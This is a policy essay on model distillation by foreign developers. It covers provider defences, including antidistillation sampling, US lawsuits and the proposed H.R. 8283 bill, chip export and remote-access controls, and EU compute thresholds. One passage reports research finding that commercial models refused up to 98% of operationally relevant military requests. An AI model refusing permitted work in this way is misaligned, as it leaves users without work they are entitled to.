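Reasoning traces are very useful for distillation, so a provider may withhold them and show customers only the answer, with or without a summary of the reasoning. Customers then find it harder to check the model's reasoning or see why an automated task went wrong. Outside researchers lose a source of evidence about how the model behaves.

Anthropic focused its autumn measures on this material. Besides running the classifier, it restricted how reasoning data can move between accounts and made it harder to probe for protected reasoning through proxy networks. It said distillers now extract 90% to 99% fewer reasoning tokens.

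Anthropic describes the evidence as early, and it measured the effect itself. It can count only the distillers it recognises, so the figure leaves out anyone who has learned to look like an ordinary customer. The reduction is also in the amount of data taken, and a student model's ability does not fall in proportion to its training data.

The data that remains could still be useful. If new campaigns totalled almost 200 million exchanges, as many as Anthropic had counted by September, and the reduction applied evenly, between 2 million and 20 million would still get through. That is more than the 800,000 samples used to train R1's student models, but several developers would be sharing them, and a new flagship model probably needs more examples than a small student. A 90% cut might still leave a large developer with enough, while a 99% cut would be much harder to make up for. The best outside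 evidence that the measures had a practical effect is a November Reuters report in which sources said safeguards had slowed Z.AI and Moonshot (The Business Times).

### Changing the text so that it teaches less

*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes a way to leave the reasoning visible while making it less useful for training. Since the provider does not know which student will learn from its text, it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. Let w be the stand-in's weights, ℓ(w) its loss on the skill that the provider wants to protect, such as mathematics, and qᵢ the probability it gives to token i. For each possible next token, the provider calculates

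aᵢ = ∇ℓ(w) · ∇log qᵢ

where ∇ marks the direction in which a quantity rises fastest as the weights change. Training on token i pushes the stand-in's weights along ∇log qᵢ. If aᵢ is positive, that push raises the loss, so the token would make the stand-in worse at mathematics. If aᵢ is negative, the token would help it. The provider then draws the next token with probabilities proportional to

pᵢ × exp(λaᵢ)

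where pᵢ is the teacher's own probability and λ sets the strength of the change.

Suppose the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, and λaᵢ is −0.5 for the more likely token and 0.5 for the other. The new probabilities are 36% and 64%. If the teacher were almost certain, at 99% and 1%, the new probabilities would be 97% and 3%. The method therefore mainly affects tokens where the teacher has several reasonable ways to continue, and it seldom changes a step on which the answer depends.

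Computing a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow. The provider instead calculates ∇ℓ once and makes a second copy of the stand-in with the weights w + ε∇ℓ, where ε is a small number. If q′ᵢ is the probability the second copy gives to token i, then aᵢ is approximately (log q′ᵢ − log qᵢ)/ε. Generating each token then requires only two extra runs of a small model.

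In the paper's experiments on mathematics problems, students learned less from the altered traces than from ordinary traces from an equally accurate teacher. A higher λ harms the student more but eventually makes the teacher less accurate too. The experiments used small models, and a real student may respond differently from the stand-in. Every paying customer would also receive the altered text, including those who just want a clear solution. Anthropic's October figures come from controls on access and reasoning, so they don't show how well altered text would work in a large commercial service.

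### What private lawsuits can reach

An owner that identifies a distiller can sue for breach of contract, because the large American providers' terms forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and a developer that gets the outputs from a broker or finds them on the web may not have done so. The owner would also have to prove its loss, which could be hard because the distiller paid for many of the queries. In X Corp. v. Bright Data (2024), a federal court held that copyright law overrode a platform's contractual ban on copying public posts, and a distiller could try a similar argument.

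The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access authorised. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer had not violated the Act by searching a database in exchange for money, because he was entitled to use the database. A customer who honestly opens an account with an AI developer and then trains another model on the answers is in a similar position. The developer has a stronger claim against someone whose access it has already revoked. In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), an appeals court found a violation because Power Ventures had kept using Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop.

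Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 counts misrepresentation among the improper ways to obtain a secret, which could cover accounts opened under false identities. But the Act expressly allows reverse engineering, and learning how a model behaves by querying it looks much like that. A provider will also struggle to argue that its model's answers are secret when it sells them to anyone. Hidden reasoning is easier to defend as a secret, so a company that withholds its model's reasoning traces may strengthen its legal position as well as make distillation harder.

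Copyright offers the least protection against distillation. In Thaler v. Perlmutter (2025), an appeals court confirmed that a work needs a human author, which a model's answer usually lacks. Copyright also does not protect ideas or methods, and a student model that learns to solve equations has learned a method. Distillation does not copy the teacher's weights either.

A model owner that wins in an American court may still be unable to collect damages from a company whose staff and assets are in China. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado writes that the computer-fraud and trade-secret Acts are probably too weak to stop coordinated extraction by companies with state ties.

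### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

U.S. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) on 15 April 2026. The bill would have the government identify and punish distillers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 43 votes to 0 after a session on 22 April, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from IAPS, a think tank that supports the bill but wants it strengthened.

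Under the bill, a "model extraction attack" is the unauthorised extraction of a closed American model's capabilities in order to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The querying must also do at least one of these things:

- get round access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions
- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials
- break terms that specifically forbid using outputs to train or improve another model

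A breach of terms is therefore enough to meet the definition, even if the customer used its real name. The definition sets no minimum volume. Officials could infer the purpose from the number and pattern of queries, a focus on particular abilities, coordination between accounts, or timing that matches another model's development.

The bill applies to foreign persons only. Companies based in or controlled from China or Russia automatically count as "entities of concern". A company from any other foreign country counts as one if it carries out or attempts such an attack. A French start-up that trained on Claude's answers against Anthropic's terms would fall under the bill, but an American start-up that did the same would not.

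The government would have 180 days after the bill became law to assess who has carried out attacks and who supplies the attackers with accounts. Operating a tool that hides users' locations for the sake of free expression would not by itself make someone an account supplier. Officials would publish the attackers' names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" for up to five years, but could not reveal a model owner's confidential information without the owner's permission.

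A committee of government agencies would then vote on adding companies, and affiliates in which they hold at least 50%, to the Commerce Department's Entity List. Companies on that list need a licence to receive controlled American technology, and officials normally refuse one. The President could also, but would not have to, use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 to freeze a company's property under American jurisdiction and forbid transactions with it. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* defends this discretion because it lets the government bargain, for instance by withholding sanctions if a developer closes its fraudulent accounts.

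The first compulsory vote could cover only 30 days of attacks. It is due 210 days after the bill becomes law, but it applies only to attacks that take place after the assessment is complete, and officials have up to 180 days to complete it. Companies behind earlier attacks could still have their property blocked or, if the attacks were recent enough, be named on the public list. To put those companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department would have to use its existing powers.

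In June Huizenga offered the text again as an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which would have attached it to a larger bill. The amendment kept the definition of extraction but gave the assessment and the public list to the Commerce Department instead of the State Department, as the committee had already done in April. It did not include the additions IAPS had recommended, such as a ban on federal agencies using models from entities of concern and a clause treating extraction as connected to trade-secret theft. That clause would have helped open a separate route to sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022.

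*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) called on 15 November for Congress to pass H.R. 8283. By early December, congressional leaders had cleared three measures on chips and chipmaking equipment for the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland). H.R. 8283 was not among them, although the final text of the defence bill had not yet appeared. Unless H.R. 8283 passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, a member will have to introduce it again. Democrats will control both houses in the next Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but the unanimous committee vote suggests that the proposal could survive the change.

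### NSTM-4 and the threat of sanctions

The day after the committee's session, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in a memorandum known as NSTM-4 that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He committed the administration to sharing information about the tactics and actors with AI companies, helping the companies coordinate, developing best practices with them and "exploring" ways to hold foreign actors accountable, but the memorandum set no penalties. He also accepted distillation as a legitimate technique, including for making open-weight models.

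Companies have had trouble coordinating because competitors that exchange information risk breaking antitrust law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing warnings by April, as The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reported, but uncertainty about the law limited the exchange. Just Security recommends a joint statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, modelled on one from 2014 about cybersecurity, followed by a law protecting such exchanges. One provider could then warn the others about a network of false accounts before it moved to their services.

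After Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most explicit threat. He said that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for Chinese companies that carried out covert, industrial-scale distillation amounting to theft of intellectual property (Güldoğan, 2026, *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*). China's commerce ministry replied that the allegations had no factual or legal basis, accused the US of "AI hegemonism" and threatened countermeasures.

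The US does not appear to have listed or sanctioned any developer for distillation by early December 2026. On 23 November the Commerce Department added the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed and six others to the Entity List, but did so over the diversion of advanced chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*.

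The Commerce Department had already added Z.AI to the list in January 2025, under the name Zhipu, for helping to modernise China's military with AI. The company later published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, so a listing does not necessarily stop a developer from keeping pace. Blocking sanctions would go further because they also cover payments, hosting and licensing. They could disrupt American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models, which is one reason Just Security recommends that officials plan exemptions and transition periods.

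### Objections to the bill

Maldonado supports the bill but objects to its reliance on terms of service. Companies write these terms for their own purposes, change them often and use them to forbid conduct that poses little danger. Under the bill, a company could widen the reach of federal sanctions by rewriting a clause. Supporters can answer that the clause must specifically forbid training another model, and that officials would still decide whether to impose sanctions. But a breach involving a few hundred queries could be enough for those officials to consider them.

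She proposes a narrower test that requires both deliberate account fraud and a systematic effort to extract capabilities. This would exclude a foreign developer that bought access openly and then broke the terms, which may seem too lenient to companies that object to the copying itself. It would still cover the campaigns that prompted the bill, since Anthropic says such campaigns often use fraudulent accounts. The narrower test seems better suited to a national-security law, and contract law could deal with the remaining cases. Congress has not settled on a definition. A bill that two House members introduced on 22 October would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology to work with industry on a definition and voluntary standards for defence (MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*).

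Officials would probably base the public list on reports from the companies whose models were copied, which compete with the accused. Maldonado wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence for each name on the list. The NSA, CISA and FBI's account of DeepSeek's teacher models contains impossible dates, which supports her case, because an accused company could point out such a mistake if it were published with the listing.

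The bill could also make researchers more cautious. A university group in Germany that trained a small model on Claude's answers to study hidden traits might meet the bill's definition if Anthropic's terms forbade the training. The bill excludes work that the model's owner permits, but this lets the owner decide which research goes ahead, including research that might embarrass it. American researchers fall outside the bill, though they might avoid working with a foreign group that officials could list. The bill is plainly not meant to prosecute academics, and Congress could remove most of the risk by adding the protections that Maldonado recommends for academic research, security testing and open-source development.

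Some critics see the bill as hypocritical because American companies distil too. These companies routinely make small models from their own large ones, and some sell distillation as a service, but in these cases the model's owner has agreed to it. The criticism is stronger for American companies that might train on a competitor's outputs without permission, since the bill would leave those cases to private lawsuits. That limit makes sense for a measure against foreign rivals, but it undermines any claim that the bill protects intellectual property in general.

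Maldonado also wants the government to explain its own practice. The Defense Department seeks models free of usage policies that could limit lawful military work, and she cites research in which commercial models refused up to 98% of operationally relevant military requests. The department therefore has a reason to train models that don't refuse such requests. She considers distillation from lawfully purchased models entirely different from extraction through false accounts, but thinks Congress should write the distinction into the bill.

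### When the teacher is an open model

Defences and sanctions can delay the next open model if its developer depends on distilling closed models, but they do not affect models that are already public. If Anthropic banned every account linked to Z.AI, GLM-5.3 would still retain whatever it learned from Claude.

Developers can also distil a model whose weights are published, using any method and without an account that a provider could close. H.R. 8283 would not apply, because it protects only models whose weights the owner keeps private. DeepSeek's MIT licence for V4 permits training on its outputs, so distilling that model does not breach its terms. Just Security describes research on how capabilities taken by a few Chinese laboratories reach others through open weights and published methods, a spread that sanctions on individual companies cannot easily stop. Uren (2026), in *America Won't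 Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, also doubts how far American measures can reach.

Output controls can therefore protect only closed models' lead of a few months over open ones. Even that protection depends on the least careful provider, because a developer that loses access to one teacher model can switch to another, as Moonshot reportedly did. A somewhat weaker teacher may work just as well. If every American provider blocked distillers, developers could still distil the best open model, but they would need their own research and computing power to go far beyond it.

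## Limiting the computing power behind open models

A developer that loses access to a closed model's outputs can try to replace them with its own reinforcement learning, which takes computing power. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and in November 2026 it extended the restrictions to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. These controls can slow the training of very large new models, but they hardly affect distillation, which needs far less computation, or the use of weights that are already public.

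### Where models use computing power

For each token it processes, a language model does about two operations per weight in use, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about three times as many operations, because the software also has to work out how to adjust each weight. If N is the number of weights in use and D is the number of tokens, training takes about 6ND floating-point operations (FLOP). Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, so its initial training run (pre-training) would have taken about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming 30 trillion tokens.

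Developers also need computing power for reinforcement learning and for producing training data. Serving users takes about 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters, about a third of what pre-training takes per token. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens would therefore have to process about 90 trillion for its users before serving had used as much computation as pre-training.

| Stage | Approximate computation | What distillation saves |
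|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6N per token | Little, if the developer builds its own base model |
| Reinforcement learning | 2N per token written, plus the adjustments | Much of it, up to the teacher's level |
| Producing training data | 2N per token written | The teacher's owner does the work, for a fee |
| Serving users | 2N per token processed | Nothing, unless the student is smaller than the model it replaces |

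A developer can also skip pre-training by starting from another company's open weights, as DeepSeek did with its six student models. This saves computing power because the weights are open, not because of distillation. A developer that publishes its own weights can also save computing power, because other companies can then serve the model on their own chips.

### Distillation as a way round chip controls

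DeepSeek's accounts suggest that distillation once saved only a small share of training costs, although supporters of action against it often describe it as a way around the chip controls. V3's final training run cost $5.6 million, and the later training behind R1 and R1-Zero cost $284,000. Even if a teacher model as good as R1 had made that later training unnecessary, DeepSeek would have saved only about 5% of the combined cost. Both figures leave out experiments and failed runs, some of which a good teacher model might also have made unnecessary.

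Distillation probably saves more computing power now than it used to, because leading developers use a greater share of theirs for reinforcement learning. It can therefore make up for part of a chip shortage, mainly after pre-training. Controls on chips and controls on distillation also reinforce each other, since a developer that can no longer distil needs more chips to reach the same level of capability.

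### The rule on remote access

American export rules cover chips, but for years it was unclear whether they also covered using chips remotely. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became large importers of advanced chips in the early 2020s, and Chinese companies that could not buy these chips appeared free to rent time on them in those countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

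The Commerce Department moved to end this with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that it filed on 16 November and that took effect three days later. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives certain companies a "significant volume" of computing power. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in a group of countries under American arms embargoes. The group has 22 members, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

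"Significant" means more than 12 million total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, and about 760 H100s reach the threshold.

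The threshold limits how much computing capacity a company can use at once, but not how long the company can use it. The table shows estimates of what a developer could do with 750 H100s, just under the limit, if each chip achieved 400 trillion useful operations per second.

| Task | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|
| Pre-training a model like Kimi K3 on 30 trillion tokens | About 2 years |
| Repeating DeepSeek V3's final training run | About 5 months |
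| Fine-tuning a model like Kimi K3 on 4.3 billion tokens of a teacher's answers | About 2.5 hours |

The V3 estimate relies on DeepSeek's own count of 2.8 million chip-hours, on chips that calculate as fast as the H100. The fine-tuning figure is optimistic, because long texts and a very large model make chips less efficient, but even at a tenth of the assumed speed the job would take about a day. The threshold can therefore obstruct the training of a new flagship model, but it is far too high to obstruct distillation into an existing one.

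To keep a company from renting just under the limit in several places, the rule counts "linked data centers" together if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Pre-training is hard to divide among unconnected sites because its chips must exchange data constantly. The rule is weaker against serving users and generating training data, which are easy to divide.

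### Customer checks and the five named countries

Chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centres have to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters should keep records of a data centre's own checks and must resolve the matter before proceeding if the data centre does not provide enough information. "Knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking.

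The rule also covers access through intermediaries. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that a licence is required when a third party uses the computing power to train or supply models for a restricted company. If a Singaporean firm rented 2,000 H100s and trained a model for a Chinese client, the data centre renting them out would need a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that data centres may now have to know who their customers' customers are, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to that information.

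The requirement can also arise after a chip has been delivered. If a data centre in Japan used its chips to serve local hospitals and then switched them to a large Chinese customer, its owner or operator would need a licence at that point.

The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or videos for users, because it does not consider them the same threat. But these systems can run on the same chips as language models, so a data centre's operator has to know what customers are using the chips for as well as who they are.

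Separately, the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. The bureau considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal and can add other countries. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the parties meet reporting requirements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a licence requirement, with an exception for preapproved entities, for the United Arab Emirates, which is not one of the five countries the bureau named for diversion risk.

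### The February deadline and the legal dispute

Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to restricted companies have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". In guidance issued on 1 December, the bureau gave the deadline as 17 February 2027 and said it would consider requests case by case, VOA reported. Lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer say it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days. The rule's effect also depends on officials, who could approve most requests or almost none.

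The bureau's legal position is open to challenge. It maintains that an October 2023 rule barring chip exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China already covered rented computing power. But in earlier guidance, the bureau had told cloud companies that providing computing power was not subject to the export rules, since the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the bureau had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress to control such services.

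A court might accept a narrower reading, under which the bureau controls the chip and only attaches a condition to its use. That would be a stronger basis than claiming to regulate a foreign company's service. WilmerHale believes the government was divided over the rule. The firm cites the unusual statement in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release.

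### Whether scarcity helps Chinese developers

Critics of chip controls argue that scarcity makes Chinese developers more efficient and pushes them to use domestic chips. They usually cite DeepSeek, which trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made to comply with the first export rules. DeepSeek wrote its own software to reduce the resulting delays. It released V3 in December 2024, more than a year after the US banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023. A ban on sales evidently takes a long time to affect developers who already own chips, whereas a ban on rental could remove capacity as soon as a contract ends.

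A shortage of chips gives developers a reason to use them more efficiently, but it does not necessarily leave them better off. DeepSeek published its methods, so an American company with ten times as many chips can use them too. If both become twice as efficient, the American company still has ten times the effective computing power. Efficiency narrows the gap only if the company with fewer chips keeps its methods secret or adopts them sooner, or if the company with more chips has less to gain from additional ones.

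The argument about domestic chips is stronger, though it concerns a longer period. Paul Triolo told VOA that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough capacity for training, and he called 2027 "a critical year" for showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. In the same report, Kyle Chan expects Chinese models to fall further behind leading American ones in the near term while China's industry becomes less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. However, China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls, so they are not the only reason it is building one.

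American policy has also tried to limit the alternatives. The November rule makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made by factories elsewhere. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" American export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). Yet in January 2026 the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips. If officials approve many of those sales, Chinese developers will have less need for rented capacity or Huawei's chips. The reported delays at Z.AI and Moonshot fit the view that scarcity hurts in the short run, but they don't show how capable Chinese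 chips will be in five years.

### Running a model that is already public

Chip controls have much less effect once a developer has published the weights. The memory needed to hold a model, in bytes, is its number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. The following results are for a model with one trillion weights.

| Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | An eight-chip Nvidia server that can hold them |
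|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | B300, with about 2.3 TB |
| 8 | 1 TB | H200, with about 1.1 TB |
| 4 | 0.5 TB | H100, with 0.64 TB |

This rules out phones, ordinary laptops and gaming computers, whose graphics cards rarely have more than 32 GB, but a company, university, government or criminal group can get enough memory by renting one server by the hour. A server with eight H100s has a combined TPP of about 127,000, or 1% of the threshold in the remote-access rule, so a Chinese company could rent one abroad without the data centre needing a licence under that part of the rule.

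A patient user can run a large open model without data-centre chips. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has one trillion weights but uses only 32 billion for each token. At 4 bits per weight, the computer reads 16 GB per token. A server that holds the model in ordinary memory and reads it at 400 GB per second could produce at most 25 tokens per second. If the weights were on a fast solid-state drive that reads 7 GB per second, each token would take more than two seconds. That is too slow for a chatbot but fast enough for someone who needs only a few answers and can leave the machine running overnight.

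Computing power still limits the scale at which people can use a published model. One server can help a small group plan an attack, but running thousands of copies to search for software flaws takes many servers, which a cloud company or government may notice. Compressing the model or distilling it into a smaller one reduces the number of servers needed. Controls on chips can therefore reduce how much people do with a published model, but they cannot restrict its use to people whom a government trusts.

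### Building controls into chips

Some researchers want the chips themselves to enforce limits, and recent papers such as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (April 2026) look for a solution there. The simplest proposal is to verify a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and the server times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 5 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 750 kilometres away. A reply that fast to a server in Kuala Lumpur would show that the chip had not been smuggled to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have some way of verifying their location.

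Location checks work against smuggling but not against remote access, because a chip in Malaysia that serves a Chinese customer is still in its permitted location. Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, examined designs that control what the chip does. Some chips would stop working unless they periodically received a new licence. Others could form fast connections only with a fixed set of chips, so a customer could run models on a few chips but not assemble thousands into a training cluster. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally record fingerprints of the weights during training, so that inspectors could later check a developer's account of what it had trained.

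These designs are aimed at large training runs. To control the use of a published model, a chip would have to identify it from a series of multiplications. The chip could be built to run only weights with an approved digital signature, but fine-tuning changes the weights and invalidates the signature. Every researcher or business that adapted a model would then need approval, which would remove much of the benefit of open weights. Reinforcement learning may also be hard to distinguish from serving users at the chip level, because it consists largely of generating text.

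Designers have not solved physical security either. An owner can keep a chip for years, open it and attack the mechanism, and one successful method may work on every chip of the same design. A remote licence also lets its issuer switch off another country's data centres. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that there were any, and has argued against building in kill switches because hackers could exploit them.

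Even a perfect mechanism would apply only to new chips from manufacturers that agreed to include it, and Huawei has no reason to adopt an American licensing system. The chips already in use have no such controls and will work for years. A single server can run a trillion-weight model, so a small fraction of these chips could keep today's open models available to anyone determined to use them.

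## How legal thresholds treat distilled and modified models

Laws in the European Union, California and New York place extra duties on developers that train a model using more than a set amount of computation. Distilled models can fall well below these thresholds, because much of the computation behind their abilities went into training the models they were distilled from.

### Why lawmakers count computation

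Models trained with more computation have generally been more capable. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe training computation as a single number that reflects both the size of a model and the amount of data it learned from, and that developers can estimate fairly easily. Developers also know this number early because they have to reserve chips before the main training run, so they can warn a regulator that a powerful model is coming before anyone can test it.

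The Commission admits that computation is an imperfect proxy for ability. It works best when all developers get about the same ability from the same amount of computation. A developer that distils gets more, because its model learns from worked solutions that only a model trained with more computation could produce.

### A worked example

DeepSeek made its 32-billion-weight distilled version of R1 from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32.5 billion weights and was trained on 18 trillion tokens. The training estimates in the table are based on 6 FLOP per weight per token and 8 billion tokens of teacher output, almost twice as many as in DeepSeek's samples. The last row adds the compute needed to generate that output, at 2 FLOP per weight per token, if the teacher is as large as Kimi K3 and the developer keeps one answer in ten.

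| Stage | Calculation | FLOP | Share of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the base model | 6 × 32.5 billion × 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 35% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's output | 6 × 32.5 billion × 8 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 0.02% |
| Writing the teacher's output | 2 × 104 billion × 80 billion | 1.7 × 10²² | 0.2% |

The total is about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for the EU's stricter rules. It would be the same if training the teacher had taken a thousand times as much computation. The fine-tuning adds less than 0.05% to the student's computation, yet DeepSeek's student reached 87% to 97% of R1's scores.

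R1 probably falls below the EU's threshold. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations per second, the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3, R1's base model, would come to about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Efficient engineering therefore also weakens the link between training computation and ability, unless V3 owed much of its ability to distillation, as US agencies claim.

The formula overstates training compute if it counts all the weights of a model that uses only some of them for each token. With 30 trillion training tokens, Kimi K3 comes to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP if all its weights count, but to 1.9 × 10²⁵ if only the weights in use do. The lower figure is the relevant one because the Commission's general method counts the operations that the chips actually perform. The Commission offers the formula only for some dense models, which use every weight for each token.

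### The EU's line and models below it

The EU's AI Act has rules for "general-purpose" models. As a rough guide, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and took more than 10²³ FLOP to train. Even small models can exceed this threshold. One of the Commission's examples has 1.5 billion weights and took about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

The EU AI Act places stricter duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the consolidated text of July 2026 in the European Commission's *Article 51*. The provider is normally the company that developed the model and released it in the EU under its own name, wherever that company is based. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed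 the threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, though protection from theft does little once the provider has published the weights.

A provider can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason. This is sensible for open-weight models, because tampering usually defeats their safeguards.

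The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The model's capabilities or impact must be equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* lists the criteria, which include the quality and size of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

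High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Commission does not consider this level fixed, and it changes as the technology advances. An open model that matches the best closed models of six months earlier might therefore not qualify on capabilities, even if it could do as much harm as those models. The Commission might then have to rely on the model's impact, such as its number of users.

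### What a developer has to count

Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer checking whether a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP must count the computation used to generate any synthetic training data that is not public. If a model generates 100 answers and the developer keeps 10, all 100 count. The developer can leave out the computation used to generate publicly available synthetic data and to train any teacher model, so the worked example stays at about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer that distils a closed model may not know how large that model is, but a wrong guess would hardly change the total.

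A developer that starts from an existing model's weights must count the computation used to train them toward a legal threshold, but a developer that trains a new model on the existing model's answers does not have to count that computation.

The legal treatment also depends on who distils the model. The Commission treats a provider's work on its own model after the main training run starts, including distillation, as part of the same model's lifecycle. A company that distils its systemic-risk flagship into a small open model may therefore have to meet the full duties for the small model too. A competitor that distilled the same flagship through an API would have a separate model and could leave the flagship's training out of its compute count.

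The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when technology makes this necessary. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI* that tens of models would soon pass the threshold, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and governments. In an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission gave priority to reviewing the compute threshold but put off work on the criteria for systemic risk. Raising the threshold would exempt models that no longer stand out, but distilled models would fall even further below it, and better criteria would do more to catch them.

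### The open-source exemption

Providers of free and open-source models do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on their models. Providers based outside the EU also do not have to appoint a representative there. All these providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk.

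For a model to qualify, its developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and anyone must be able to obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. A model does not qualify if its licence bans commercial use or requires companies to get another licence once they have a certain number of users. DeepSeek's MIT licence for V4 appears to meet the licence condition, and a model can still qualify if its developer sells access through an API, as long as the weights are free. Kimi K2's licence is harder to classify because it requires products with many users to display the model's name. The Commission generally rules out conditions based on user numbers, but it permits requirements to give credit.

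The licence may not matter for Kimi K3, because at 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP it would lose the exemption anyway. Meta's Llama 3 405B would lose it too. Austria's regulator put that model at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. Meta released Llama 3 405B before the rules began to apply in August 2025, so the company has until August 2027 to comply for that model.

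The exemption makes it harder for officials to notice a strong open model below the threshold, because the documentation it waives would have described the model's training and test results. But officials can download the weights and test the model themselves. According to LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026), the EU's Joint Research Centre was running Chinese open-weight models on its own computers in October 2026, without negotiating special access with their developers. A Commission spokesman described this as a scientific comparison, but such results could also support a designation.

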